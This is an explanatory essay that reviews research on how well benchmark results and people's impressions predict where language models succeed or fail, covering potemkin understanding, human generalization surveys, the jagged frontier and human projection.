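Models did best in Befunge-98, even though it is rarer than Brainfuck and Whitespace, so scores don't rise with the number of repositories. The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and a good Python programmer with only a manual would also struggle to write a working Whitespace program. A gap this size shows that a perfect score in Python is weak evidence that a model can write the same program in Whitespace. But the comparison isn't a pure test of reasoning, and we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from rarity. The cipher experiments are better evidence of the effect of rarity, because their rare version was no harder.

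By 2026, reasoning models did as well on simple variants as on the original tests, for example when forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. In 2024 they still did worse on harder variants and on questions with improbable answers, and the models tested in 2026 lost nearly all of their performance in the strangest programming languages.

### Potemkin understanding

These experiments compare two versions of a task. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked more generally why an exam tells us anything about questions that aren't on it. They argue that exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake every time, so one well-chosen question will expose it.

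They define X as the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as every possible poem. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people might have, including mistaken ones. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f\* on S must be f\*, so no person can answer all the keystone questions correctly and still have the concept wrong.

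Suppose people have only three interpretations of "haiku": any three-line poem, a poem with a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, and the correct one. Then we can test whether someone has the correct interpretation by asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, since only a person who has it will say no. But a model might apply the correct syllable rule to poems about nature and accept any three-line poem about machines. If the test poem is about nature, the model will also say no. It passes without having the concept, because the test only detects the mistakes people make.

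Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name. A model has it if its interpretation f matches the correct interpretation f\* on every keystone question in S but differs from f\* elsewhere. Any string it gets wrong is a potemkin. If F_l is the set of interpretations that language models can have and F_h is the set that people can have, an exam designed for people is a valid test for models when F_l = F_h. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the exam also works if models have only some of the misunderstandings that people have. The exam fails if a model can have a non-human misunderstanding that still gives the right answers to the keystone questions.

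The researchers looked for such mistakes using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They took a correct definition as a sign of understanding, reasoning that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept and apply it by classifying examples, producing examples that met given constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

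The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate measured how often a model failed to apply a concept it had correctly defined. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

These rates aren't all on the same scale. Classifying is a yes-or-no task, so random guessing gets half the answers wrong, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The other two rates are shares of wrong answers, without the doubling.

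Teachers usually want to see a student apply a concept as well as define it, so a definition alone may be too easy a keystone. The researchers therefore simulated stricter exams, which also required several correct classifications, and then checked whether a model could get ten more right. Adding questions to the exam helped only modestly. However, ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only 35% of the time.

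The researchers also tested whether the models had a consistent but wrong idea of each concept or no stable idea at all. They had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. The average inconsistency was 0.22 on the doubled scale, which means the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored much higher, at 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks for concepts it had defined correctly, so inconsistency is unlikely to explain its failures.

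Finally, Mancoridis and colleagues automated the search. A model that had correctly answered a benchmark question wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also graded answers that it had made slightly wrong on purpose. If it marked its own answer wrong or an altered answer right, it had made a mistake in either the answer or the grading. The method misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake, so they call the result a lower bound. The score was 0.62, which is again doubled, so the mismatch rate was 31% of grades. This is a lower bound only if the questions are sound. A model may write an ambiguous question, to which two different answers could both be reasonable.

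### Whether people make the same errors

The argument depends on the claim that people who can define a concept can also use it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, calls this "just wrong", though it allows that the gap between defining and using a concept may be smaller in people. It also complains that doubling the error rates inflates them, but the doubling is a matter of presentation that readers can undo. The point about people is more serious. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to it with examples of errors that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. This response is convincing for rhymes but less so for the psychology questions, in which models had to find biases in posts from an online forum and were graded against experts' judgements. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with an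 expert about whether a particular post contains it.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people and 46 models on short everyday scenarios, each with two possible endings. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Most people and most models chose "warmer", but the soup gets colder because it isn't on the stove.

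People were right 71% of the time, but their accuracy depended on details that have no bearing on the answer. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. People were also better at reasoning about someone north of Chicago than about someone north of a painting. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, and some defended them.

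Models did poorly on many of the same questions as people. The closest match among 46 models was Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model. Its results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and question format. Because this is the best match, it overstates how closely models in general match people. The correlation was 0.40 on scenarios that differed only in an irrelevant object.

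The researchers then looked for the source of the similarity inside the models. They replaced the activations of a single attention head on one scenario with its activations on a slightly different one. Changing "north" to "south" should change the answer, whereas changing a painting to a mountain should not. This let them identify the heads that respond most to relations and those that respond most to irrelevant content. Switching off the content heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. So the model represented the abstract relations, but its human-like errors came mostly from elsewhere. These results don't show whether human errors have a similar origin, and the same experiment can't be done on people.

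The study weakens both halves of the case for potemkins. Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier work in which people who could state the difference between odd and even numbers still often mistook 798 for odd. So even in people, a correct definition does not guarantee correct use, and some failures to apply a concept may be quite human. The most accurate models, however, were less like people. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the scenarios right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, largely by avoiding common human mistakes. People who want to rely on such a model can therefore no longer guess its remaining errors from their own. The potemkin study also tested concepts that people learn in class, while Studdiford and Lupyan tested snap judgements about kitchens and compass directions. Human misunderstandings might be orderly for class concepts and erratic for snap judgements.

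### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Wu and colleagues use this distinction to defend their comparison of models with people. They expect that a person who does badly at base-9 addition under time pressure could get it right with enough time. On this view, human failures on altered tasks are often failures of performance, and a model's failure would be stronger evidence about its competence if extra time didn't help.

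The distinction is easy to abuse, because people can excuse any error as a failure of performance. Studdiford and Lupyan think people's errors in their scenarios are too consistent and predictable to dismiss this way. Yet they accept that the same people can step back and see they were wrong, which suggests that those people had the knowledge. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people can represent the situation abstractly but usually don't.

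A natural way to test whether a language model lacks an ability is to keep the model fixed and give it more help. If better instructions let the same model decode a rare cipher, it had more ability than its first score suggested. *Strategy-Induct* found this for several models. o1-preview's success is weaker evidence, because the model differs from GPT-4 in its training as well as in how much it writes before answering. In base-9 addition and the esoteric programming languages, most of the gap remained even with extra examples. This is consistent with a lack of competence but can't prove it, because a better prompt might always exist.

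Someone deciding whether to use a model now mainly needs to know its performance under the prompts and time limits they will use. Competence matters more to someone who can change those conditions, because it helps them judge whether a better prompt is worth trying or the model needs more training.

### Predicting success from what a question demands

If similarity to an earlier task is a poor guide, one alternative is to describe each question by the demands it makes and learn which demands a model can meet. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It uses 18 scales, which cover abilities such as reasoning and attention, fields of knowledge, and features of the task such as how uncommon it is. A language model rates each question on every scale, starting from 0 for no demand. The researchers rated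 questions from 63 tasks this way and collected the answers of 15 models. They then used a model's record of successes and failures to train a small predictor, which estimates from a new question's ratings whether the model will get it right.

This worked better than predictors based on the wording of the questions, especially for tasks and benchmarks that weren't in the predictor's training data. For models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, about 88% of the predictions were correct. The significance of that figure depends on how often the model succeeds. If the model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success is right 80% of the time, and a predictor with 88% accuracy makes two fifths fewer errors.

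The method can only use differences that appear in the ratings. Decoding a shift of 2 takes the same reasoning as decoding a shift of 3, so the two tasks would have nearly the same profile on the ability and knowledge scales. Yet GPT-4's accuracy was 2% on one and 76% on the other. The method could predict this gap only if the rater recognized that one of the shifts is much rarer in text.

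## 2024: measuring how people generalize from a model's answers

Most people try a few questions on a chatbot and use the answers to judge what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured how people form this judgment and whether it leads them to use the model for tasks it does well. Their best-known result is that more capable models can do worse than smaller ones when mistakes have serious consequences, but this result has weaker support than their measurements of people.

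### How a better model can do worse in use

The human deployment distribution is h(x|f), the share of question x among the questions that people choose to put to model f. With these shares in place of a test's fixed ones, the model's performance in use is

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)),

where t is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

One model dominates another if it correctly answers every question that the other does. On any fixed test, the dominating model scores at least as high. Vafa and colleagues give an example in which it nevertheless does worse in use. Model 1 can do all arithmetic and nothing else. Model 2 can do all arithmetic and also multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type:

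| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 correct | 100 correct |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 correct | 0 correct |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 correct | 100 correct |
| Score on a test of all 300 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Questions the user gives it | Arithmetic only | All 300 |
| Score in use | 100% | 66.7% |

The user sees model 1 fail at calculus and gives it only arithmetic questions. After seeing model 2 solve a multivariable calculus problem, the same user assumes it can also solve easier calculus problems, as a student could, and gives it all the questions. Model 2 is at least as good as model 1 on every question, but a third of the answers the user gets from it are wrong.

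This can happen with any two models where one dominates the other, as long as the better one gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. Suppose people ask the better model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The better model then scores 0 in use and the weaker one scores 1. Nobody chooses questions this way, so the proof shows only that a ranking from a fixed test doesn't have to hold in use, where it depends on how people choose their questions.

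The score in this example also leaves out how many correct answers the user got. Model 2 gave 200 and model 1 gave only 100, but the shares in h(x|f) add up to 1 however many questions the user asks. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −c, and a question the user keeps back is worth 0. Model 1 is then worth 100 and model 2 is worth 200 − 100c, so model 2 is worse only if c is greater than 1. The researchers later built this penalty for mistakes into their score.

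### The survey

To study how people choose, Vafa and colleagues assume that people use a model where they believe it will succeed. They write b(x|f) for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. Once the person has seen the model's answer to another question, x′, the belief becomes b(x|x′, f). The human generalization function is the rule that produces this second belief. The change in belief is

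Δ = b(x|x′, f) − b(x|f).

The researchers recruited English speakers through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. After passing two comprehension checks, each person worked through 15 pairs of questions, which typically took 12 minutes and paid $2.50. For each pair, they estimated how likely a large language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model.

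The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. MMLU supplied 57 tasks, with factual questions on subjects from mathematics to law. BIG-Bench Hard supplied the other 22, which its designers chose because language models did poorly on them. The researchers dropped six tasks that they thought people would struggle to understand, and removed questions longer than 750 characters.

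In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people's beliefs did not change at all. This is reasonable, since the questions in most random pairs have little to do with each other. An answer about a television sitcom, for example, gives little reason to change one's mind about arithmetic. But this makes random sampling inefficient, because most of the about 267 million ordered pairs would show no change.

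The researchers therefore looked for pairs of questions that changed someone's belief using a bandit method, which divides its choices between the options that have worked best so far and others that might work better. The survey ran in seven stages. After each one, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs. They took most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of BERT's ranking and the rest from elsewhere. BERT got better at finding pairs that changed beliefs as the survey went on.

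The seven stages produced 18,480 responses. For a final test set, the researchers collected at least eight responses to each of 492 pairs and kept the majority answer. The published total of 18,972 counts each of these pairs as one response, although the researchers collected nearly 4,000 responses to them. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the top 1% of BERT's ranking and one third from the bottom 1%, and 43% of all the test pairs changed people's beliefs. Because of this selection, the dataset can show what kinds of answers change people's minds, but not how often this happens in everyday use.

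Some respondents also explained their estimates. One assumed that a model couldn't do well on questions that people can answer by searching online. Another guessed that the model has "a database of regular and already answered questions", which would make such questions easy. Vafa and colleagues measure the human generalization function in the aggregate, which they name as a limitation because people may generalize differently from one another. If these two respondents saw the same correct answer to a trivia question, they might revise their beliefs about the next one in opposite directions.

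### Which answers change people's minds

The researchers next tested whether a program could predict whether a belief would change, given the two questions and whether the model had answered the first correctly. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair where the belief changed than to one where it didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

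| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Only whether the first answer was correct | 0.60 |
| The same, plus whether both questions come from one task | 0.69 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the survey | 0.81 |
| Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned on the survey | 0.76 |
| Llama-2 13B, fine-tuned on the survey | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted with 10 examples | 0.54 |
| GPT-4, prompted with 10 examples | 0.64 |

BERT's result shows that people's generalizations follow a pattern and that the text of the questions contains much of the information needed to predict them. But the test pairs came from the top and bottom 1% of BERT's ranking, so 0.81 probably overstates how well it would do on pairs in between. Even a predictor that used only which group a pair came from could have reached 0.79, if all the changes were in the top group.

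Vafa and colleagues also suggest that larger language models seem to lose some of the information people use to generalize. The table is weak evidence for this. Among the fine-tuned models, the larger Llama-2 did better than the smaller one. GPT-4 saw only 10 examples, while BERT trained on 18,480. The researchers also estimated GPT-4's probabilities from five yes-or-no answers per pair, so only six scores were possible. They acknowledge that better prompts might help. The sample prompt in their appendix is also contradictory. It states that the first question was answered correctly, then asks how to react to its being answered incorrectly. If the real prompts had the same flaw, it would have handicapped the Llama and GPT models but not BERT, which received the information in a different form.

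Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. The researchers used BERT to predict belief changes for 10,000 random pairs of questions, once as if the model had answered the first question correctly and once as if it hadn't. The average predicted probability of a change was 0.32 after a right answer and 0.46 after a wrong one. BERT was trained on pairs chosen to change beliefs, so both figures are probably too high for random pairs. The gap between them is better supported, because the survey responses show the same pattern.

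It can be rational to learn more from a wrong answer than from a right one. Suppose strong and weak models are equally common. Strong models correctly answer 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, while weak models correctly answer 50% and 10%. Before seeing any answers, a person should expect a model to get a hard question right 35% of the time. If it gets an easy question right, Bayes' rule raises this to 43%. If it gets the easy question wrong, the figure drops to 15%, a change more than twice as large. BERT similarly predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change people's beliefs about whether a model could answer a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer was more likely to.

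### Judging people and judging models

A sensible rule for learning about people may still mislead when applied to a language model. In one of the study's examples, people saw a model answer a question about David Hume's moral philosophy correctly, and became more confident that it could tell which of two stories described something clearly wrong. Llama-2 70B answered the first question correctly and failed the second. It also worked out where one player ended up after some trades of position in a football team, but got a nearly identical puzzle wrong. After a correct answer in economics, people expected it to manage

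((−8 · 1 · −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 · −7)),

which equals −3, and it didn't. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate such failures, so they say nothing about how common they are.

A small experiment compared people's judgements about other people with their judgements about models. It used only high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles about the order of three objects. The researchers collected 300 answers from 15 people, along with answers from language models. A new group of respondents then saw one answer and estimated the chance that whoever gave it would get another question right. They knew that some answers came from people and others from AI systems, but not which.

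The researchers grouped 585 of these estimates as below 30%, between 30% and 70%, or above 70%. People were wrong more often than models when respondents expected a wrong answer, and right more often when respondents expected a right one. A difference in overall ability can't explain this, because it would have made the models either more accurate than people in both cases or less accurate in both. Respondents' estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when a person had given the answers.

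In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan explains that language models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would". This fits the later argument by Mancoridis and colleagues that exams written for people can test models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. But the experiment's direct evidence is narrow, with two tasks and 15 people on the human side. Vafa and colleagues limit their conclusion to these questions, models and respondents. MIT's article is less careful and says only that participants "did quite well" with people and much worse with language models.

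### A score for people's expectations

Someone can be wrong about a model by doubting it on a question it would get right, or by trusting it on one it gets wrong. The second mistake is often worse, for example when the question is about a drug dose. Vafa and colleagues therefore scored expectations with a measure they call weighted generalized accuracy. For one question it is

ℓ(y, b) = y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b),

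where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on the model's wrong answers. If the belief is 0.8, the score is 0.8 when the model is right and 0.2α when it is wrong.

Each α corresponds to a level of confidence at which someone would start to use the model. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses α, using the model breaks even when b = α(1 − b), or b = α/(1 + α). An α of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and an α of 99 gives 99%. The researchers averaged the score over 500 random pairs of questions and divided by the highest possible average, so that perfect foresight would score 1.

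| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.387 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| StripedHyena 7B | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

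GPT-4 scores best at a threshold of 50% and worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a small model from early 2023, scores best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that they use the models too widely and get worse results when mistakes are serious.

The researchers used BERT to estimate the beliefs behind this table, because the survey never asked about most of the 500 pairs. If BERT predicted that a belief wouldn't change, they kept the belief a person would have had before seeing any answer. Otherwise they adjusted it using the average belief that survey respondents held after seeing right answers or after seeing wrong ones. BERT's errors therefore affect the table. BERT predicts only whether a belief will change, so the size of each change is based on averages.

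### What the high-stakes scores measure

Let q be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, B the average belief on those questions, and D the average doubt, 1 − b, on the questions it gets wrong. The score in the table is then

[q · B + α(1 − q) · D] / [q + α(1 − q)].

This is a weighted average of B and D. As α grows, the score approaches D, the average doubt on the questions the model fails. In the limit, the score no longer depends on q, so a model gets no credit for failing rarely. Suppose one model fails half of all questions, with an average doubt of 0.39 on those, and another fails one question in a hundred, with an average doubt of 0.38. When α is large enough, the first model gets the higher score, even though the second makes a fiftieth as many mistakes and a user harmed by each mistake would much prefer it.

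One can estimate these quantities from GPT-4's published scores. With q = 0.76, B = 0.63 and D = 0.37, the formula gives all four scores to within 0.002 if the middle columns are for thresholds of 95% and 98%. Those columns are labeled 90% and 95%, but no values of q, B and D fit those thresholds. The labels are probably a mistake, because a similar table in the study's appendix uses thresholds of 50%, 95%, 98% and 99%. On these estimates, GPT-4's wrong answers make up 97% of the weight at the 99% threshold, so its score there is already close to the limit.

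The estimates also imply that the average belief was about 63% both on the questions GPT-4 got right and on those it got wrong, so the beliefs in the table contained almost no information about where GPT-4 would fail. One likely reason is that the 500 pairs were random, and the survey had shown that people seldom change their beliefs when they see a random pair. So the table mostly tests people's expectations in cases where they don't generalize at all, and doesn't separate these from the few cases where they do.

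A simple example shows how the reversal could then arise. Suppose people's belief that a model will answer a question correctly is 65% after they see a right answer and 57% after a wrong one, whatever the two questions are about. Their average belief is then 63% for a model that is right 76% of the time and 60% for one that is right 38% of the time. On the questions each model fails, the average doubt (one minus belief) is therefore 0.37 for the better model and 0.40 for the weaker one, close to the table's scores for GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% threshold. The better model scores lower because it gives more right answers, which make people slightly more optimistic about every question, including those it fails. This doesn't require an odd gap like the one in the calculus example. At a threshold of 50%, the same beliefs give the better model the higher score, because beliefs above one half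 score better when the model is right.

The score also never applies the threshold. Someone who insists on 99% confidence wouldn't use GPT-4 on a question where they put its chances at 63%, so its failure there wouldn't harm them, but the formula still penalizes that belief heavily. A test of whether cautious people use large models too much would count the questions on which their belief passed 99% and check how many of those the model got wrong. There might be few such questions, because the average beliefs in this table are far below 99%.

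The differences are also small, with only 0.013 between the best and worst models at 99%, and the researchers give no standard errors. If GPT-4 failed 24% of 500 questions, its score depends mainly on about 120 of them. If beliefs about these questions vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is only a guess, the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is not much larger than its standard error. The scores fall fairly steadily from weaker to stronger models, so noise may not fully explain the differences, but the example above would produce the same trend.

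Vafa and colleagues repeated the analysis with weighted cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, and got a similar reversal. GPT-4 was still the best model at a threshold of 95% and became the worst only at 99%. This result is inconclusive because weighted cross-entropy also penalizes accurate beliefs at such high thresholds. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, reporting a belief of about 8% gives the best expected score at α = 99.

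So the table doesn't show that more capable models do worse in high-stakes use, but MIT's account says without qualification that they "tend to perform worse than smaller models in high-stakes situations". The general argument still holds, because it depends only on the calculus example, and the cases of misplaced confidence in Llama-2 70B are real. We don't know how often such cases occur in practice or whether they are more common with better models.

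### From the survey to real users

The survey's respondents judged an unnamed model after seeing a single answer, which suited the survey's purpose of isolating that answer's effect. But the table then uses the same initial beliefs about Alpaca and GPT-4. People who knew which model they were using would probably expect less of Alpaca, and might give it fewer questions from the start. Their beliefs would also depend on what they had read and how the model had handled their own work.

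People who use a model regularly see many answers. Vafa and colleagues suggest that one might predict the effect of several answers by applying Bayes' rule to the effects of single ones, but they didn't test this. Two later experiments suggest that this may be too simple. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that people updated at only about half the Bayesian rate and carried beliefs over between unrelated tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that whether errors came on easy or hard tasks affected people's expectations but did not significantly affect their reliance on the tool.

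In MIT's account of the study, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who wasn't involved in it, suggests that people who see unexpected mistakes may also stop using the model. Poor generalization would then lead to too little use instead of too much. Weighted generalized accuracy penalizes misplaced doubt, but only very slightly at a threshold of 99%.

No one seems to have repeated the survey or the table with newer models. All eight models in the table date from 2023 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. People may have changed too, since Rambachan suggests that they could get better at judging language models simply by using them more. The study recommends repeating the survey over time.

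The closest follow-up, *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), also studies how predictable models are, but uses programs instead of people to make the predictions. It collects the results of 41 language models, including three versions of GPT-4o, on individual questions from harder benchmarks. It pairs each model with an assessor, a program trained on the model's past results to estimate its chance of answering a new question correctly, without seeing its answer. The model answers the questions with the highest estimates, and the assessor rejects the rest. The main score is the largest share of questions that the pair can accept while keeping the error rate on them below a chosen limit, such as 5%, 10% or 20%.

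Unlike weighted generalized accuracy, this score rewards a model for being right often and ignores failures on rejected questions. A model that always fails is perfectly predictable but scores zero, because the assessor can't safely accept any questions. In the calculus example, suppose the user trusts both models most on arithmetic and can't tell the two kinds of calculus apart. With an error limit of 10%, the user can safely give each model the 100 arithmetic questions and little else, so model 2's extra ability no longer counts against it. If the user learns to recognize single-variable problems, they can safely give 200 questions to model 2.

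An assessor can learn a model's peculiarities from thousands of graded answers, but a person usually sees only a few answers and has nobody to grade them. *PredictaBoard* therefore can't show whether people have become better at predicting newer models. Pacchiardi and colleagues do cite a 2024 test by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than random guessing.

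## 2023 to 2026: how people learn where models fail, and whether they can be taught

People who use a model at work have to decide which tasks to give it, and a bad guess can make their work worse than if they had worked without it. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by randomly assigning 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

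Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of the consultants 18 subtasks in developing and launching a product, which GPT-4 could do well. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work of 40% higher quality. The other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4 by requiring them to combine a spreadsheet with material from interviews. On this case, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

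"Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" calls the boundary of what a model can do a "jagged frontier" because AI helps with some tasks and worsens results on others that seem about equally difficult. The researchers chose the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The drop of about 19 points in correct answers therefore shows what can happen when people use a model on a task it can't do, but not how often they use one that way. The scores also don't show what the consultants expected of GPT-4 before they used it.

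### Projecting human difficulty onto a model

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for a model too, which they call human projection. In their account, someone judging a person or a model assumes a success rate p(a, d) that rises with ability a and falls with difficulty d. Failures on easy tasks are then the strongest evidence of low ability, and successes on hard tasks are the strongest evidence of high ability.

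In the earlier example of strong and weak models, a weak model is ten times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy question (50% versus 5%), but only 2.25 times as likely to fail a hard one (90% versus 40%). So it makes sense to lower your estimate of a model's ability much more when it fails an easy question, provided that "easy" means easy for the model. If d measures difficulty for people, and the model's success doesn't depend on d, failing an easy question should lower your estimate no more than any other failure.

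To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right and people got 67%, but ChatGPT's success on a problem was uncorrelated with how difficult the problem was for people.

The researchers then paid 1,133 other people to predict performance on these problems, some for a randomly chosen person and the rest for ChatGPT. Each participant estimated the chance of success on one problem, saw the result on another, and revised the estimate. As the researchers expected, estimates fell more after a failure on a problem that people find easy, and rose more after a success on one that people find hard.

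However, participants projected less onto ChatGPT than onto people. If ten percentage points more people had failed a problem, participants lowered their initial estimate by 6.5 points for a person and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The correct figure for a randomly chosen person is ten, because the researchers defined difficulty as the share of people who fail. So participants gave difficulty too little weight when predicting people and too much when predicting ChatGPT, by roughly similar amounts.

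People can also project onto a model their own sense of which texts are similar. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a parenting chatbot that sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat and one about the best brand of baby food are both useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors by Dewey. One group saw errors that a person might make, and the other saw stranger errors that parents had rated as equally useless.

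Participants' belief in Dewey's performance fell 80% more after the strange errors than after the other kind. Afterwards, 39% of the group that saw the strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. The same chatbot had made both kinds of error, so the two groups can't both have judged it correctly. In one group 1.3% went on to use Dewey, and in the other 3.3% did, but that is only about six people and fifteen people, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on belief.

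### All-or-nothing adoption

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. If people think of a model as having one general level of ability, they will tend to use it for everything or for nothing.

Dreyfuss and Raux derive the result formally for a manager with two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard. The manager assigns each kind to people or to AI, observes the results, and always assumes that tasks harder for people are also harder for AI. If AI does better than people on the hard tasks, the manager concludes that AI has more ability and must also do better on the easy ones. Using AI for only one kind of task is therefore never a stable choice for this manager, even when it is the most profitable.

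They then had 117 people make 60 such decisions each, with feedback after every one. On the easy problems people succeeded 78% of the time and AI 66%. On the hard problems people succeeded 23% of the time and AI again 66%. At the end, each participant chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to split them:

| Who does the problems | Easy ones correct | Hard ones correct | Total of 20 |
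|---|---|---|---|
| People do all | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI does all | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

Half the participants saw an AI that had a name and whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. In this group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% chose the best split. The other half saw the AI described as a neutral "black box", and only 15% of them gave it everything, while 73% chose the best split. Making a model seem less human may therefore help people notice where it is weak.

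Even in the first group, more than half found the split that the theory rules out, so the theory describes only some people. Those who gave AI everything lost little, since they could expect 13.2 correct answers instead of 14.4. With such a small difference and only 30 decisions on each kind of problem, some of them may not have seen enough results to tell who was better at the easy ones.

### Whether errors fall where people expect them

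Projection would do no harm if models failed mostly on what people find hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and transforming information such as a list or a schedule. They asked people how hard the questions were and converted the answers to a difficulty score, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50.

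Models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose, and the correlation was high almost everywhere. The questions in this study covered a far wider range of difficulty than the TIMSS problems given to ChatGPT, with sums of up to 100 digits. A relationship that is obvious over such a range can disappear among school problems, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. People are therefore right to expect more errors on much harder questions.

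People can't rely on there being a level of difficulty below which a model makes no errors. If one model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and another gets 100% and 20%, both do worse as difficulty rises, but only the second is safe to use on easy questions without checking. Zhou and colleagues found almost no models of the second kind. No LLaMA model reached 60% even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easy questions.

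The study also counted how often models avoided a question, for instance by declining to answer, which early models often did. Larger models with further training to follow instructions were right more often, but they also gave plausible wrong answers much more often, and people who checked the answers frequently missed errors on difficult questions. The title calls the newer models "less reliable" for these reasons.

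The models in the study date from 2020 to 2023. Zhou and colleagues also published dozens of examples of the same problems in later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the problems were.

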